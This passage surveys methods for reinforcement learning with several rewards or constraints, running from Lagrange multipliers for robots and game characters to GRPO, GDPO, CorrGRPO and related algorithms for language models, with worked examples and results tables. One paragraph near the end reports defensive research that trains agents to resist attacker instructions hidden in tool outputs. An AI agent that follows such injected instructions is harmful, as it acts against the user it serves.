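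*ReLOAD* (2023) notes that the average of all the strategies from training can converge to the best one, but the final strategy isn't guaranteed to. An engineer could use the average by storing every strategy and picking one at random for each episode, but this is clumsy with large networks. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), such swings left one method's final strategy in violation of its constraint. Another existing method removed most of the swings, but its reward stayed far below the best possible. Two new methods damped the swings and came close to the best strategy. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, for example in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026).

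The alternation can also be part of the solution. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired strategy. Its method adds the multipliers to the state, so that the strategy can react to them, and keeps updating them while the system is in use. The paper proves that the resulting actions follow the optimal strategy. A courier robot built this way would carry λ over from one delivery to the next, raising it after each fast delivery and lowering it after each careful one, and so would drive fast seven times in ten without choosing at random.

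### Five requirements in one arena

Roy and colleagues used multipliers for their game character, with thresholds that a designer can write down directly. Each component is 1 if a certain event happens at a step and 0 otherwise, so its average is the fraction of steps at which the event happens. A limit of 1% of the time in lava becomes a threshold of 0.01. With other kinds of component, a sensible threshold can be hard to guess. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which researchers first had to train a system without constraints to see what values were typical.

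These shares are averages over steps from different episodes. If all the episodes were equally long, a character could spend one episode in a hundred entirely in lava, never touch it in the others, and still meet the lava requirement.

Receiving the components separately also lets the system train one network per component to predict that component's future total, and combine the predictions using the current multipliers. A single network for the combined reward would have to adjust its predictions every time a multiplier changed. Roy and colleagues also had to update the multipliers slowly, because in preliminary experiments, very frequent updates based on large samples of partly outdated behaviour made the multipliers overshoot.

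When Roy and colleagues imposed one requirement at a time, the character met it and reached the goal within three million steps. They then imposed five at once, adding limits on speed and on time spent off the ground. The character met all five but didn't learn to reach the goal. It had settled on trivial behaviour that met every requirement, and it could hardly change that behaviour without temporarily violating one. Reaching the goal was the quantity to maximise, not a requirement, so the algorithm gave it lower priority than all five.

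They solved this by making success a sixth requirement, that the character reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The character then met all the requirements. It learned much faster when they used the success multiplier to increase the weight of the main reward as well, because the main reward also gives credit for getting closer to the goal. The method also worked with four of the requirements on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and jump-pads, where training took up to 50 million steps.

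The comparison with hand-tuned weights is uneven because the runs with five requirements lasted ten million steps each, while each run in the grid search lasted three million. Some of the 343 combinations might have succeeded with ten million steps. Still, the designer had to choose only the thresholds and didn't need a new set of runs for each extra weight.

If the thresholds are infeasible, the multipliers keep growing. Suppose the courier's only requirement is to average at least 6 on each component. The thresholds add up to 12, but the scores add up to 10 under either Fast or Careful, so each round leaves a combined shortfall of 2. With one multiplier per component and a step size of 0.1, the two multipliers together grow by at least 0.2 per round. The courier always favours the component with the larger multiplier, which keeps the two close together. Their ratio therefore approaches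 1 to 1, which is also the ratio of the weights in the certificate that proves the conflict.

Roy and colleagues tested the effect on a neural network by imposing an impossible requirement, that the character never touch the ground. The multiplier grew throughout and learning collapsed. Performance did not recover even when they replaced the requirement with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that their sum plus the weight of the main reward is always 1. An impossible requirement can then take up most of the weight but cannot make the updates arbitrarily large.

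A growing multiplier is therefore a useful warning of a conflict, but it isn't proof, because the multiplier also grows when a strategy that meets the requirement exists but the system is slow to find it.

### Strict priorities

A designer who cannot set thresholds or trade-off weights may still know which component matters more, and can rank the components in strict priority so that lower-ranked ones only break ties.

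However, this order lets a tiny gain on the first component outweigh any loss on the second. If the courier company puts speed first and an engineer develops a strategy that scores (9.9, 10), Fast still ranks higher at (10, 0), so the robot gives up ten points of care for a tenth of a point of speed. Measured averages also almost never tie exactly, so chance differences on the first component can decide the choice, and the lower components may have no influence.

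Designers can create more ties by making the top component coarser. If safety is a yes/no check, all safe strategies tie on it, and the next component determines how they rank. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* builds on this idea with a reward design in which the designer sorts the requirements into three classes, with safety first, then the target, then comfort.

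The main example is a car on a walled track. The safety requirement is never to hit a wall, and the target is to complete a lap. The five comfort requirements are to stay near the centre, drive above a minimum speed, drive below a maximum speed, steer gently, and change the controls smoothly. These can conflict with safety, because a car that never drops below the minimum speed and never steers sharply will hit the wall on a tight bend.

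The method gives every state of the car a number called its potential:

potential = S + S × T + S × T × (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅).

S is 1 if the car is clear of the walls and 0 if it isn't. T measures progress and rises from 0 to 1 over the lap. Each C is 1 if the car meets the corresponding comfort requirement, and falls towards 0 as the violation grows. Halfway round the track, a car that fully meets four comfort requirements and scores 0 on the fifth has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If it hits the wall, the potential is 0. Comfort has little effect near the start of the lap and none after a crash.

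The potential alone does not impose a strict order. A perfectly comfortable car halfway round has a potential of 4, while an uncomfortable one that has covered 90% of the lap has 1.9. At each step, however, the system receives a basic reward (1 for achieving the target, 0 otherwise) plus only the change in potential since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes cancel over an episode except for the values at the start and the end. The paper uses this to show that a strategy that is best under the full reward is also best under the basic one. The extra reward therefore gives feedback long before the first completed lap without changing what counts as success.

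Under this guarantee, comfort has little effect on the total reward because it doesn't appear in the basic reward. If the changes in potential cancelled perfectly, a smooth lap would earn no more than a jerky one that ended in the same state. But the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so each step keeps about 1% of its potential, and a comfortable drive earns slightly more. That may be part of why comfort improved in practice.

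The researchers compared their reward with two weighted sums and with rewards that experts had written for each task. The table gives the share of test episodes that met both the safety and target requirements:

| Task | Hierarchical reward | Equal weights | Weights decreasing by class | Experts' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 73% | 69% | 75% | 74% |
| Following another car | 99% | 73% | 81% | 97% |
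| Landing a spacecraft near an obstacle | 91% | 91% | 91% | 72% |
| Two-legged walking | 96% | 40% | 43% | 99% |
| Two-legged walking on rough ground | 85% | 3% | 3% | 29% |

The weighted sums did as well as the hierarchical reward on two tasks and failed almost completely on the hardest. The comparison included only two sets of weights, neither of them tuned, so the table mainly shows how unreliable untuned weights are.

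The order also doesn't settle conflicts within a class. When the researchers added the comfort requirements to the driving task, the share of time with smooth control rose from 32% to 70% and the share below the maximum speed rose from 36% to 99%, but the share above the minimum speed fell from 89% to 48%. The method adds the five comfort scores together, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. A later version of the work, *HPRS*, covers eight tasks and reports that the method improves comfort without compromising safety or the target.

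The designer sets this trade-off before training by assigning each requirement to a class. If the car can't meet all the requirements at once, the order of the classes is meant to make it sacrifice comfort first, and the car doesn't report doing so. This is reasonable on a sharp bend, but the designer can't use the order to specify how much risk is acceptable. Berducci and Grosu therefore combine the order with user-set limits on safety violations. Their algorithm is designed to ensure, with high confidence, that no update to the strategy increases the number of safety violations.

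### Stopping at good enough

People facing several requirements often don't maximise anything. A driver wants to arrive safely, comfortably, legally and within a reasonable time, but doesn't try to save every possible second. The economist Herbert Simon described this behaviour, known as satisficing, in 1947.

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026 conference paper) turns this idea into a training method. The designer writes pass-fail tests, which check whether a whole episode meets a requirement, and indicative tests, which measure a quantity over the episode, such as average speed. The goal is a strategy whose episodes pass all the pass-fail tests.

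To learn which behaviour is better, the system compares pairs of past episodes:

1. If both episodes pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the episode that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass the same number, the system goes through the tests from the one that past episodes failed most often to the one they failed least. The first test that only one episode passes decides.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, the indicative measurements decide, beginning with the one that the system judges to have improved least so far.

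A neural network trained on these comparisons scores each episode from its indicative measurements. The system then spreads that score over the individual steps and trains on the result with a standard algorithm. The designer still has to choose the thresholds, but not the weights.

For the courier with thresholds of 3, Middling passes two tests on every delivery, while Fast and Careful pass one each. Middling therefore wins the comparisons, which score each delivery separately, even though no multiplier could select it. A strategy with scores of (10, 10) would only tie with Middling, because exceeding a threshold earns no extra credit. This is a disadvantage if the company would welcome extra speed after all.

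Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In one task, a two-legged robot has to run at a speed of 8 with its torso upright and above a height of 1.2. The standard reward for this task gives height three times as much weight as uprightness, then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on speed. A robot trained on this reward ran upright but too low. The robot trained with tests met both posture requirements and matched the first robot's speed, though Yu and colleagues don't claim it reached 8. It was less steady than the first robot on all three measures. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test for variation in height, which the original requirements didn't cover.

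They prove that training brings the strategy closer to the target if the learned score never ranks a more distant episode above a nearer one. They don't prove that their comparisons satisfy this condition. For example, an episode that fails one test by a wide margin ranks above one that narrowly fails two, though it isn't obviously closer to meeting the requirements.

If the thresholds are infeasible, no episode passes every test, but the comparisons still produce a ranking. With courier thresholds of (6, 6), Fast and Careful pass one test each and Middling passes none, so Middling, the compromise, ranks last. Which of the other two ranks higher depends on past failures. If the robot has mostly driven fast, the care test has the lower pass rate, so Careful ranks higher until the robot has driven carefully for long enough to reverse the order. The robot could therefore alternate between them,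 as it did with multipliers, and the only sign of a conflict would be that the number of passed tests stops rising.

### Leaving the trade-off to the operator

All these methods require a decision before training. Alternatively, a system can prepare for many trade-offs and let the operator choose later. It can learn a set of strategies and store their value vectors, as the courier did when its company won the glassware contract, or learn one strategy that takes the trade-off as an input.

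*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) uses the second approach. The system explores with one main reward but stores the reward components of every step separately, so it can calculate what a step would have earned under a different reward without repeating it. In one version, about half of the training updates use the main weights, and the rest multiply each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. The network receives the chosen reward along with the state, so it can learn which behaviour suits which reward. Performance dropped significantly when the network did not receive the reward.

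After training, the operator can change the behaviour by changing the input, without further learning. Nauman and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots by asking for different running speeds, standing heights or penalties for effort. Average performance on these alternative objectives was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training. This approached the performance of a system that had also explored under the alternative objectives and used three times as many steps. Results were weaker for behaviours further from the main task, because the robot had gathered little experience relevant to them.

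The method is mainly meant to improve performance on the original reward, and it did so by about 10% across 23 tasks. The alternative rewards least like the original tended to help most, although the effect of a single reward ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. Conflicting components can therefore be useful during training even if the operator never changes the trade-off.

The operator of such a system chooses weights or similar settings, which don't correspond directly to requirements. If the courier's network took the weight on care as its input, an operator who wanted an average of (7, 3) would have to alternate between a setting for Fast and one for Careful, and no setting would reliably produce Middling. A method for designing drug molecules in Roy's thesis takes a goal as its input instead, which is closer to how people state requirements.

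Infeasible thresholds are easy to overlook here, because the network produces some behaviour for every input. The operator has to measure the value vector at several settings and compare each vector with the thresholds. If none meets the thresholds, they may be infeasible. Alternatively, the network may have failed to learn a strategy that would meet them, or the operator may be able to meet them on average by mixing two of the settings.

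## Training language models on several rewards at once

One way to train a language model on several rewards is to add up each finished response's scores using fixed weights. But the usual training algorithm rescales this total before using it, which can remove the difference between meeting one requirement and meeting two, and can cancel the effect of the weights.

### Comparing a response with its group

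Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm gives each one a training signal, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics question and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. The first answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each.

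Each token (a word or piece of a word) in a response is given that response's advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every response in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect. Older methods needed a second neural network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it needs less computation.

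With several rewards, developers usually add them up, then calculate each response's advantage by subtracting the mean total and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, there might be two yes/no rewards and two responses, the first of which meets neither requirement. If the second response meets one requirement, the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If it meets both, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between the totals.

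In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that the second case should produce a stronger signal because the better response met two requirements instead of one. GRPO favours the better response in both cases, but it loses information about how much the second case's group should count relative to the other groups in the same training batch.

### Normalising each reward separately

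GDPO, short for "group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization", changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation.
2. Add the results for each response, multiplying each by its weight if the rewards have different weights.
3. Rescale the sums over the whole batch, so that the signal doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

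In the first case above, the responses differ on one reward, which contributes ±0.71, and tie on the other, which contributes 0. In the second case, both rewards contribute ±0.71, so the advantages before the last step are ±1.41.

In larger groups, GDPO can also separate responses with the same total. Suppose that a designer rewards a model for correct answers and for short ones, with equal weights, and that the model writes these four answers:

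| Answer | Correct | Short | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO ties the first three answers, while GDPO ranks the correct one highest. Only one answer is correct but two are short, so correctness counts for more after GDPO's normalisation. This helps if the rarer requirement is also the more important one, but the designer weighted the two equally and did not specify this preference.

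### When the separate signals cancel

GDPO doesn't break every tie. Liu and colleagues write that three responses that each have a total reward of 1 get non-zero advantages if the totals come from rewards such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). But with equal weights, the first reward normalises to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and the second to (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), so they add up to zero for every response.

Any two equally weighted rewards also cancel under GDPO if their total is the same for every response in the group. The second reward is then a constant minus the first, so it has the same spread and exactly opposite deviations from the mean. For such pairs, GDPO therefore has no signal whenever GRPO has none. Unequal weights prevent the cancellation, but they also make the totals differ, so GRPO has a signal as well.

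With three or more rewards, GDPO can distinguish between responses that all have the same total. Suppose four responses score (1, 0, 0, 0) on the first reward, (0, 1, 0, 0) on the second and (0, 0, 1, 1) on the third. Every total is 1, so GRPO has no signal. The normalised rewards add up to 0.13 for each of the first two responses and −0.13 for each of the others, because the first two met the rarer requirements.

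The cancellation matters in practice because correctness and brevity often conflict. If a model writes four answers and the only correct one is the only one over the length limit, the two rewards are exact opposites. The model then learns nothing from the group under either method, even though one answer is correct.

### Tool calling and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model writes a request to another program in a fixed format. One reward was 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the request matched a reference. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 4,000 examples and averaged five runs for each method. They evaluated the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark.

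| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| 1.5 billion | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| 3 billion | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

A simpler repair, tested on the smaller model, leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the two-response example, this gives advantages of ±0.5 in one case and ±1 in the other, instead of the same values in both. But the model trained this way never used the correct format, and its accuracy was 29.3%, slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO.

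Some of GDPO's gain may come from implicitly giving the format reward more weight. The correctness reward has a range of six points and the format reward a range of only one, so differences in correctness tend to dominate the total. Normalising the rewards separately puts them on the same scale. A GRPO run with a heavier weight on format would show how much of the improvement this explains.

The mathematics experiments don't have this problem, because both rewards were yes/no, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

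| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% correct, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% correct, 85.6% too long | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% correct, 71.3% too long | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

All three models lost accuracy on AIME under both methods, though the smallest lost almost none with GDPO. Qwen3-4B lost 9.1 points with GRPO and 6.8 with GDPO. However, most of the original responses broke the length limit. Qwen3-4B originally kept to the limit in 28.7% of its responses, so at most 28.7% were both correct and short enough. After GDPO training, at least 56.8% were, because 56.9% were correct and only 0.1% were too long. If the limit is a real requirement, GDPO roughly doubled, or more than doubled, the share of responses that met both requirements, despite the lower accuracy.

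By the same calculation, the smallest model met both requirements in at most 8.5% of responses before training, between 12.3% and 23.1% after training with GRPO, and between 22.9% and 29.4% after training with GDPO.

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer over-long responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate on all five benchmarks with the smallest model, but on only three with DeepSeek-R1-7B and two with Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues say that the tool-calling results are averages over five runs, but do not say this of the mathematics results, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

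In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained on programming problems with three rewards, for passing tests, staying within the length limit and running without errors. The versions trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, within 0.7 percentage points of each other on each of four benchmarks. The GDPO version produced fewer over-long responses and fewer programs with errors on all four.

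### Why the easier reward comes first

In the mathematics experiments with both GDPO and GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its accuracy fell. Accuracy then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

A model can meet a length limit by stopping sooner, while solving more problems requires better reasoning. Scoring answers against others in the same group widens this gap in difficulty. If all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, they tie on correctness, so only length affects the training signal. Answers often differ in length early in training, so the model is rewarded for brevity in many groups, even those that contain no information about correctness.

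Liu and colleagues tried lowering the weight on the length reward when training DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the correctness weight at 1. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased the share. They attribute the weak effect of the smaller reductions to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards.

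Another reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If four answers are all wrong and two of them are short, a length weight of w gives totals of w, w, 0 and 0. The standard deviation is proportional to w, so the weight cancels, and the short answers get an advantage of 0.87 whether w is 1, 0.5 or 0.01. The weight has an effect only in groups where the answers also differ in correctness.

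GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward, so halving the length weight halves the length signal relative to the correctness signal. But its last step rescales the whole batch, which restores much of the length signal if few groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. Even a low length weight is enough to shorten answers when this doesn't reduce correctness, because no other reward then penalises the change.

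### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward itself so that only correct answers received the length reward, a technique they credit to earlier work. With equal weights, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer earns 1 and a correct short answer earns 2. In the hierarchical reward for the car on the walled track, progress similarly counts only while the car is safe.

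This conditioned reward removes the pressure to be brief when every answer in a group is wrong. In a group whose only correct answer is too long, the short wrong answers no longer receive any reward, so only the correct answer gets a positive advantage.

The table gives the AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which began at 55.4% accuracy with 85.6% of its responses too long.

| Method and length reward | Accuracy | Too long |
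|---|---|---|
| GRPO, for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, for correct short answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, for correct short answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the change raised accuracy above its starting level, but many more responses exceeded the length limit. The violations were concentrated on the hardest benchmark. On MATH, where the model solves over 90% of problems, only 1.4% of responses were too long. This fits the design of the reward, which gives the model no incentive to be brief on problems it cannot solve.

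It is unclear whether the change improved the joint satisfaction rate. With the original length reward, between 52.9% and 53.1% of GDPO's AIME responses were both correct and short enough. With the conditioned reward, the figure could be from 45.4% to 57.7%, depending on how many of the long responses were correct. The change was less useful for GRPO, whose accuracy rose on AIME, stayed the same on one benchmark and fell on the other three.

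The weights became easier to use. Lowering the weight of the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long responses on both MATH and AIME, as a designer would expect.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, trained diffusion language models, which can produce several tokens in one step, with one reward for accuracy and one for the number of tokens per step. If every response to a prompt was wrong, only speed would distinguish the responses, so the researchers discarded the prompt and drew another. They also normalised the two rewards separately, as GDPO does. Without separate normalisation, training on a set of school mathematics problems was noisier and slower, and the reward peaked at a lower level.

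### Dividing by correlations instead

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, a September paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, keep the total reward but change what GRPO divides it by. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which is the square root of its variance. For two rewards,

variance of the total = variance of r₁ + variance of r₂ + 2 × covariance of r₁ and r₂.

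The covariance between two rewards is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. A positive covariance makes the divisor larger and the advantages smaller, which moderates the effect of overlapping rewards. But the covariance also depends on scale, so a reward with a wide range can dominate the divisor. In one of the paper's examples, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance of the total.

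CorrGRPO therefore uses correlations, which always lie between −1 and 1. If two rewards both vary within the group and have correlation ρ, then

advantage = (total − mean total) ÷ √(2 + 2ρ).

If only one reward varies, the divisor is 1. The formulas compare as follows for two responses and two yes/no rewards (with GDPO's values before its last step):

| Requirements met by the two responses | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
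|---|---|---|---|
| None, and one | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 |
| None, and both | ±0.71 | ±1.41 | ±0.5 |
| Only the first, and only the second | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CorrGRPO gives the first two cases the same signal, so it doesn't fix the problem that motivated GDPO. GDPO treats meeting both requirements as a larger achievement, whereas CorrGRPO treats agreement between rewards as redundancy, so listing the same reward twice doesn't double the signal. Either view can be right. Two reward models that both measure accuracy are largely redundant, but correctness and safety are separate requirements even if the same response meets both. A correlation within a small group cannot distinguish these situations.

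CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages in a group by one positive number, which differs from group to group, so the order of the responses and the ratios between their advantages stay the same. Groups whose responses differ only on a reward with a small weight have much less influence on training. For example, if two programs differ only on a format reward with weight 0.05, GRPO gives them advantages of ±0.71 and CorrGRPO gives them ±0.025. CorrGRPO thus preserves the effect of the weight, which cancels out in GRPO when responses differ on only one reward.

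The formula can produce very large advantages when two rewards are exact opposites but have different weights. The correlation is then −1 and the divisor is almost zero, but the totals still differ. If two responses have rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the published code would produce advantages of about ±250. With equal weights, the totals tie and the problem disappears.

### What CorrGRPO improved and what it didn't

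Hu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,641 programming problems. Seven rewards covered format, syntax, compilation, running without errors, passing all the tests, similarity to a reference program and speed. Passing the tests had the largest weight, at 0.60, and running without errors had 0.25. Averaged over four benchmarks, CorrGRPO solved more problems than GRPO at every size:

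| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 51.49% |

The 7-billion-parameter model improved most on the 228 test problems from the training dataset. It solved 55 of them (24.12%) after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 36 (15.79%) after GRPO. However, CorrGRPO did not raise the share of its programs that ran without errors, which was a component of the reward. That share was 80.70% both before and after training, compared with 85.53% after GRPO.

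The smaller signals for minor rewards may explain the trade-off. If no program in a group passes the tests but some run, GRPO gives a full-sized signal for running. CorrGRPO reduces that signal in line with the running reward's weight of 0.25, so groups where some programs pass have more influence on training. Someone who needs working programs would probably accept the result, because a program that runs but returns wrong answers is of little use, though it might not be acceptable for a system that fails badly whenever a program crashes.

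CorrGRPO's gain also looks smaller when compared with newer algorithms instead of plain GRPO. DAPO and CISPO, versions of GRPO whose other changes to the update are unrelated to having several rewards, already averaged 50.68% and 50.30% without CorrGRPO on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Adding CorrGRPO raised DAPO's average by only 0.24 points and CISPO's by 1.26, and it lowered GDPO's by 0.67.

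Hu and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on tool calling. CorrGRPO raised the average share of calls with every part correct by 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points over GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, function names became slightly less accurate while parameter values became more accurate, and the share of fully correct calls rose from 63.4% to 67.6% on the dataset it had trained on. That test set has only 80 examples.

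The last experiment tested agents, which are models that use tools over several steps to carry out tasks. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's output, and an agent can avoid them by using no tools, but then it cannot complete its task. One reward was for completing the user's task under attack, and the other was for not following the attacker's instructions. Hu and colleagues' joint score counts a user's task as completed only when the attack fails. On the benchmark used for training, this score rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 84.5% to 86.0% for the 7-billion one, but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for the 8-billion one. The two smaller models followed the attacker's instructions slightly more often than with GRPO, though still in fewer than 2% of cases. On a separate benchmark of such attacks, all three models followed them less often, in 5.5% to 8.0%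 of cases instead of 8.8% to 13.9%.

### Saturated rewards, changing stages and single tokens

GDPO normalises each reward separately, and as a side effect, a requirement that the model nearly always meets can still produce some of the largest signals in the batch. For example, if 15 of 16 responses are short, the one long response gets a normalised length reward of −3.75.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SA-MRPO, a method that reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. SA-MRPO normalises each reward as GDPO does, then multiplies its weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how far the batch average has risen from the lowest possible reward (0) to the highest (1), and γ controls how strongly s reduces the weight. With γ = 1, a length reward at 95% of its maximum has its weight multiplied by 0.05, and a correctness reward at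 40% has its weight multiplied by 0.6. If a short wrong answer has normalised rewards of 1 for length and −0.5 for correctness, GDPO adds them up to 0.5, but SA-MRPO gives −0.25, so training discourages the answer. The log-sigmoid reward described earlier flattens in a similar way, but for each response separately.

Wang and colleagues compared SA-MRPO with GDPO on five mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in three combinations of model and rewards. SA-MRPO had higher accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though each configuration had only one training run. It also produced more responses that broke the length limit in 10 comparisons, but these never exceeded 1.7% of responses. SA-MRPO doesn't protect a requirement once the model has learned it. It also assumes that a low average reward leaves room to improve, which may be false if the problems are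 too hard or the reward is noisy.

A model learns different requirements at different stages. To account for this, He, Bi and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (*SAW*, 2026) weighted each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, recalculated for every batch. A yes/no reward that 95% of responses earn gets a value of 0.23, and one that 40% earn gets 1.22. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.16 and 0.84.

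In the tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the model learned the format only later. So a simple format requirement isn't always easier to learn than correctness, and a rule that always favoured correctness would have been wrong here. SAW made the model learn the format sooner, but the final gains were small. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SAW raised accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. It added less than 3% to the training time, whereas an older method that compares the gradients of the rewards added about 160% to 190%.

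All these methods still give every token in a response the same advantage. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that gives each reward's signal mainly to the tokens that affect it. In one example, a model writes a database query that is in the right format and runs, but uses "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". GDPO adds the signals from the two successes and the failure and gives every token the total, so the wrong symbol gets the same signal as the correct parts.

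Their method, MRTPO, finds the relevant tokens in three steps:

1. The model processes its own response again, with the information behind every reward added to the prompt, such as the required format, any error message and the reference query.
2. It processes the response again without the information behind one reward.
3. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two passes count as most relevant to that reward.

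The method multiplies each token's signal by (1 − β) + β × (its relevance ÷ the average relevance). If β is 0.5, a token with three times the average relevance gets twice the normal signal, and an irrelevant one gets half. The multipliers average 1, so the total signal for the response stays the same. The method needs no extra model, but it needs one more pass over the response for each reward, plus one for the full prompt.

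On database queries, MRTPO averaged 68.6% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 67.3% for GDPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 73.2% and 71.6%. The larger model's gain is well beyond the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The smaller model's gain is less certain because its GDPO runs varied by 1.7 points.

### Other groups' tests of GDPO

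Four of these research groups also compared GDPO with ordinary GRPO, using both as baselines for their own methods. None of the four developed GDPO, so their comparisons serve as independent tests of it.

| Tested by | Task | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Programming | 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| | | 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| | | 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% |
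| | | 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling | 1.5 billion | 32.55% | 33.82% |
| | | 3 billion | 36.27% | 35.58% |
| | Summaries (out of 20) | 1.5 billion | 18.20 | 18.80 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 7 billion | 33.2% | 42.6% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Database queries | 3 billion | 65.37% | 67.32% |
| | | 7 billion | 70.93% | 71.55% |
| | Following instructions | 4 billion | 61.12% | 61.37% |
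| | | 7 billion | 56.54% | 56.67% |

GDPO was ahead in nine of the twelve comparisons, but usually by less than two points. He et al. only partly confirmed NVIDIA's tool-calling results. They used the same training data and the same two model sizes, with a newer version of the benchmark, and found that GDPO had an advantage for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

The instruction-following results are also weaker than GDPO's rationale suggests. Each prompt had five to thirteen constraints, each with its own reward. Liu and colleagues calculated that GDPO's advantage in telling responses apart grows with the number of rewards, so these prompts should have favoured it. The differences of 0.25 and 0.13 points are smaller than the variation between training runs.

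The large difference in mathematics comes from a strict length reward, which fell to zero at 2,048 tokens. Before this training, the model averaged 47.8% accuracy and 2,212 tokens per response. GRPO reduced these to 33.2% and 834 tokens, and GDPO to 42.6% and 487 tokens. GDPO did better on both requirements, but neither method kept the original accuracy. SAW reached 47.4% accuracy and SA-MRPO 49.9%, with about 855 tokens each. The difference between those two is no larger than the variation between runs.

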